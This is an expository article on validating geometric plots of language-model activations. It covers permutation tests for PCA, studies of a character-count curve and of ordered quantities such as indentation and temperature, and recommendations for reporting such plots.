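Suppose five points have the coordinates (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation r of 0.8, so PC1 explains (1 + |r|)/2 of the variance, or 90%, which seems like strong evidence of a line.

A permutation test shows what chance would produce by keeping the first coordinates in place and putting the second ones in each of the 120 possible orders. PC1 explains 71% of the variance on average, and at least 90% in 16 of the orders. The p-value is 16/120, or 0.13, so 90% is well within the range of chance. The 71% average is far above the 50% one might expect for two dimensions because any chance correlation in the shuffled data increases PC1's share.

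Larger datasets have too many orders to list, so the analyst draws m random ones. If b of them give an explained variance at least as high as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The choice of what to shuffle depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling each coordinate separately tests only whether the coordinates are correlated, and in language models they nearly always are. For a plot of averages, the analyst should shuffle the category labels among the individual texts, recompute the averages and run PCA again. If every topic appears with every emotion, as in the emotion study, shuffling the emotion labels within each topic keeps the topics balanced across emotions. Sequences, such as a path through the layers, need a random-walk null model instead.

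A low p-value means only that the categories differ more than random groups would. The difference could still come from something that varies with the categories, such as text length. Neither this test nor the held-out points and random labels used to check supervised axes can show that the model uses what the plot displays.

### Finding the character-count curve

Gurnee and colleagues provide the most thorough example of testing whether a model uses a curve. Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text must also predict the line breaks. This depends on how many characters the current line already has, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word is. The model receives only tokens, with no information about their length. Claude 3.5 Haiku still predicted the breaks correctly, with high probability, by the third line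 for every width from 15 to 150 characters.

The team started with probes and interventions rather than a plot, but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mix of token position and line width. They made more progress with the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In one prompt, two features were active on the last word, one for counts from about 35 to 55 and the other for counts from about 45 to 65. By averaging every feature's activity at each count, the team found ten features that together cover the whole line. Usually two are active at a time, which suggested that the features approximate a continuous curve.

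They plotted the 150 averages only after that. The first six components explain 95% of the variance of the averages, so a three-dimensional plot has only about half the dimensions the curve needs. A curve rebuilt from the ten features alone followed almost the same path, with slight kinks.

Averaging makes the count look more precise than it is for a single token. A probe trained to choose among the 150 counts for individual tokens had a typical error of five characters. Two neighbouring dots on the curve may therefore look distinct even though the model can't reliably distinguish their counts.

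### Why the curve has ripples

The vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls below zero, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and it appears in the plot as ripples in the curve.

They explain the ripples as a compromise between the number of dimensions and the length of the vectors. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing the counts along a single line would take only one, but the vectors for high counts would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep the counts apart with vectors of similar length.

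A circle of positions shows why the similarity rebounds. Ideally, each position would resemble only its near neighbours, so a graph of similarity against distance would have one narrow peak. Such a peak is a sum of many waves, but five dimensions have room only for a constant and the two slowest waves, each of which takes two dimensions. If all five dimensions have equal weight, the similarity of two positions separated by an angle g is

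(1 + 2 cos g + 2 cos 2g) / 5

This falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. The missing faster waves would have cancelled these swings. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve without PCA.

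The helix in the plot would be weak evidence for this explanation, because PCA produces waves from almost any smooth sequence. The rebound in similarity is better evidence, because in an ideal random walk with its mean subtracted, the similarity to a given point also falls below zero with distance from it but never becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the average vectors, the probe directions and the feature directions.

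### Changing the count inside the model

In the first intervention, the team removed the part of the activations in one early layer that lay along the leading principal components of the 150 averages, then measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but changed little otherwise. For comparison, the team also removed the same number of random directions. The result shows that predicting line breaks depends on something in these components, but not that the shape matters. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace found by PCA may contain other information, though they consider this less of a problem here because the count is active on most tokens.

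The second intervention changed the count to a chosen value. In the test prompt, the lines are 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word, " aluminum." with its space and full stop, needs ten characters, so a line break is correct. The team replaced the model's vector a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average vector for a count of c. They did this in three early layers and at the last two tokens, with the count at the earlier token set six lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six leading components was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

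This is stronger evidence than the removal because the output changes with the count the team inserts. There is also less doubt about the gaps between points than with the weekdays, since the curve has 150 averages instead of seven. The six-component test does not show whether the first three components alone would be enough.

The team then studied how the model uses the curve. Attention heads are units that compare the current token with earlier ones. Certain heads compare the current count with the width of an earlier line, which the model stores at the line-break token. Their weights rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a result, these heads respond most strongly just before a line is full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not line up counts and widths this way.

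Several of these heads work together, each with a different offset, because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The rotation also explains why the model needs more than one dimension for the count, since a linear map can only stretch or flip points on a line, not rotate them.

Finally, the team used the mechanism to make a prediction about new text. The heads that attend to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of code changes. The team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. As they had predicted, this drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the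 prediction substantially mostly looked like code or delimiters, and insertions that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The explanation is still incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles uncertainty about the count or how it estimates the width from several lines of different lengths.

### Other ordered quantities

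Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied bracket nesting depth, code indentation, row and column position in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text. For each quantity, they trained linear probes on individual tokens and ran PCA on the average vector for each value.

| Quantity | Best probe score on new tokens, by model | Components needed for 90% of the variance of the averages |
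|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53 to 57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 98 to 100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94 to 95% correct | 2 to 3 |
| Table row | 75 to 82% correct | 1 to 4 |
| Numeric magnitude | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 | 4 to 5 |

Numeric magnitude was partly decodable, but the averages for different magnitudes followed no clear order in the PCA plot. None of the 20 autoencoder features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it, at any layer tested in the Gemma models. A probe can therefore decode a quantity even when no orderly curve appears. However, the probes had an R² above 0.93 on their training tokens but much lower scores on new ones, which narrows the gap between the probe and plot results.

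The result for brackets is less convincing than its single component makes it seem. In the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Bassi and Tomar show, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 is separate from them. If ten averages coincide and one is elsewhere, PC1 explains all the variance even though the averages form two clusters rather than a curve. In Qwen, PC1's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumped to nearly 100% in the middle layers. Extreme vectors at the first token could cause this, because a text often starts with no indentation and a table starts at row 0. Repeating the PCA without unusually long vectors would test this explanation.

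Bassi and Tomar then replaced each token's position along the first three components of the averages with the position of a token that had a different value, left the rest of the vector unchanged, and tested the probe again. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy fell from 93% to 43%. Replacing positions along three random directions changed it by only 0.1 percentage points. The contrast was similarly large in most cases. The main exception was numeric magnitude in Qwen, where the drop in R² was only about seven times as large as for random directions.

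Three random directions are a weak control because they contain almost none of the variance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions with as much variance as the first three components would be a fairer control. The design also partly guarantees the result, since the probe relies on differences between values and the intervention swaps the directions in which those differences are largest. The drop also occurs for numeric magnitude, which has no clear curve, so this test does not detect shape.

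The researchers claim only to show where the information is concentrated. They measured the probe's answers, not the model's output, so they do not know whether the model relies on these directions.

### Steering between averages

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* does measure the model's output. It plots layer 19 vectors from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including temperatures, ages, years, colours and days. For the steering tests, it divides each concept's range into five to ten bins and computes an average vector for each bin. It then moves a prompt's vector from one average to the next in small straight steps, within the components that explain 90% of the variance.

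For temperature, the team used a prompt of the form "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is" and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. This shows that the order of the averages affects the output, which a plot can't establish.

It is weaker evidence for a continuous curve because, as with the weekdays, the path goes through the averages in order and layer 19 of 32 is fairly late. The path also consists of straight segments, so it can't show whether the curvature matters. Steering straight from the coldest average to the hottest would be a useful comparison.

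The autoencoders offer a partly independent check, because their training does not use the concept labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. Features can each cover one small region, a few shared features can act as coordinates for the whole curve, or a larger number of features can partly overlap. The team found the last pattern, which they call dilution, in real activations. For example, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, so neither shows the full range of temperatures.

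The researchers therefore grouped features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias without using those labels, so the choice of prompts is less likely to have created them. The researchers also found a new curve that seems to reflect uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing.

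### What a published plot should report

A reader can judge a plot only if its caption or accompanying text describes the choices behind it. This description can be brief, as it is for the character-count plot.

| Item | What to report | Character-count plot |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The texts, and how many there are | Prose wrapped at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters |
| Layer | The model, the layer and the part of the layer | Claude 3.5 Haiku, residual stream, layer 2 |
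| Token | Which token positions supply the vectors | All tokens, grouped by character count |
| Averaging | What one dot averages, and whether this came before the projection | One average per count, computed before PCA |
| Scaling | Centring, rescaling and any vectors left out | Centred, as usual in PCA |
| Components | Which components the plot shows | PC1 to PC3, then PC4 to PC6 |
| Variance | The share explained, and of which vectors | 95% of the variance of the averages, in six components |
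| Checks | Comparisons with chance, and interventions | Removal compared with random directions; replacing the count; inserted characters |

Authors who plot averages should report the share of variance that the plotted components explain, both among the individual vectors and among the averages, and the number of vectors averaged for each dot. For neighbour embeddings, they should also report the settings and random seed. They should say how many layers, prompts and pairs of components they looked at before choosing the plot, because a ring found on the first attempt is better evidence than one found among 1,225 panels.
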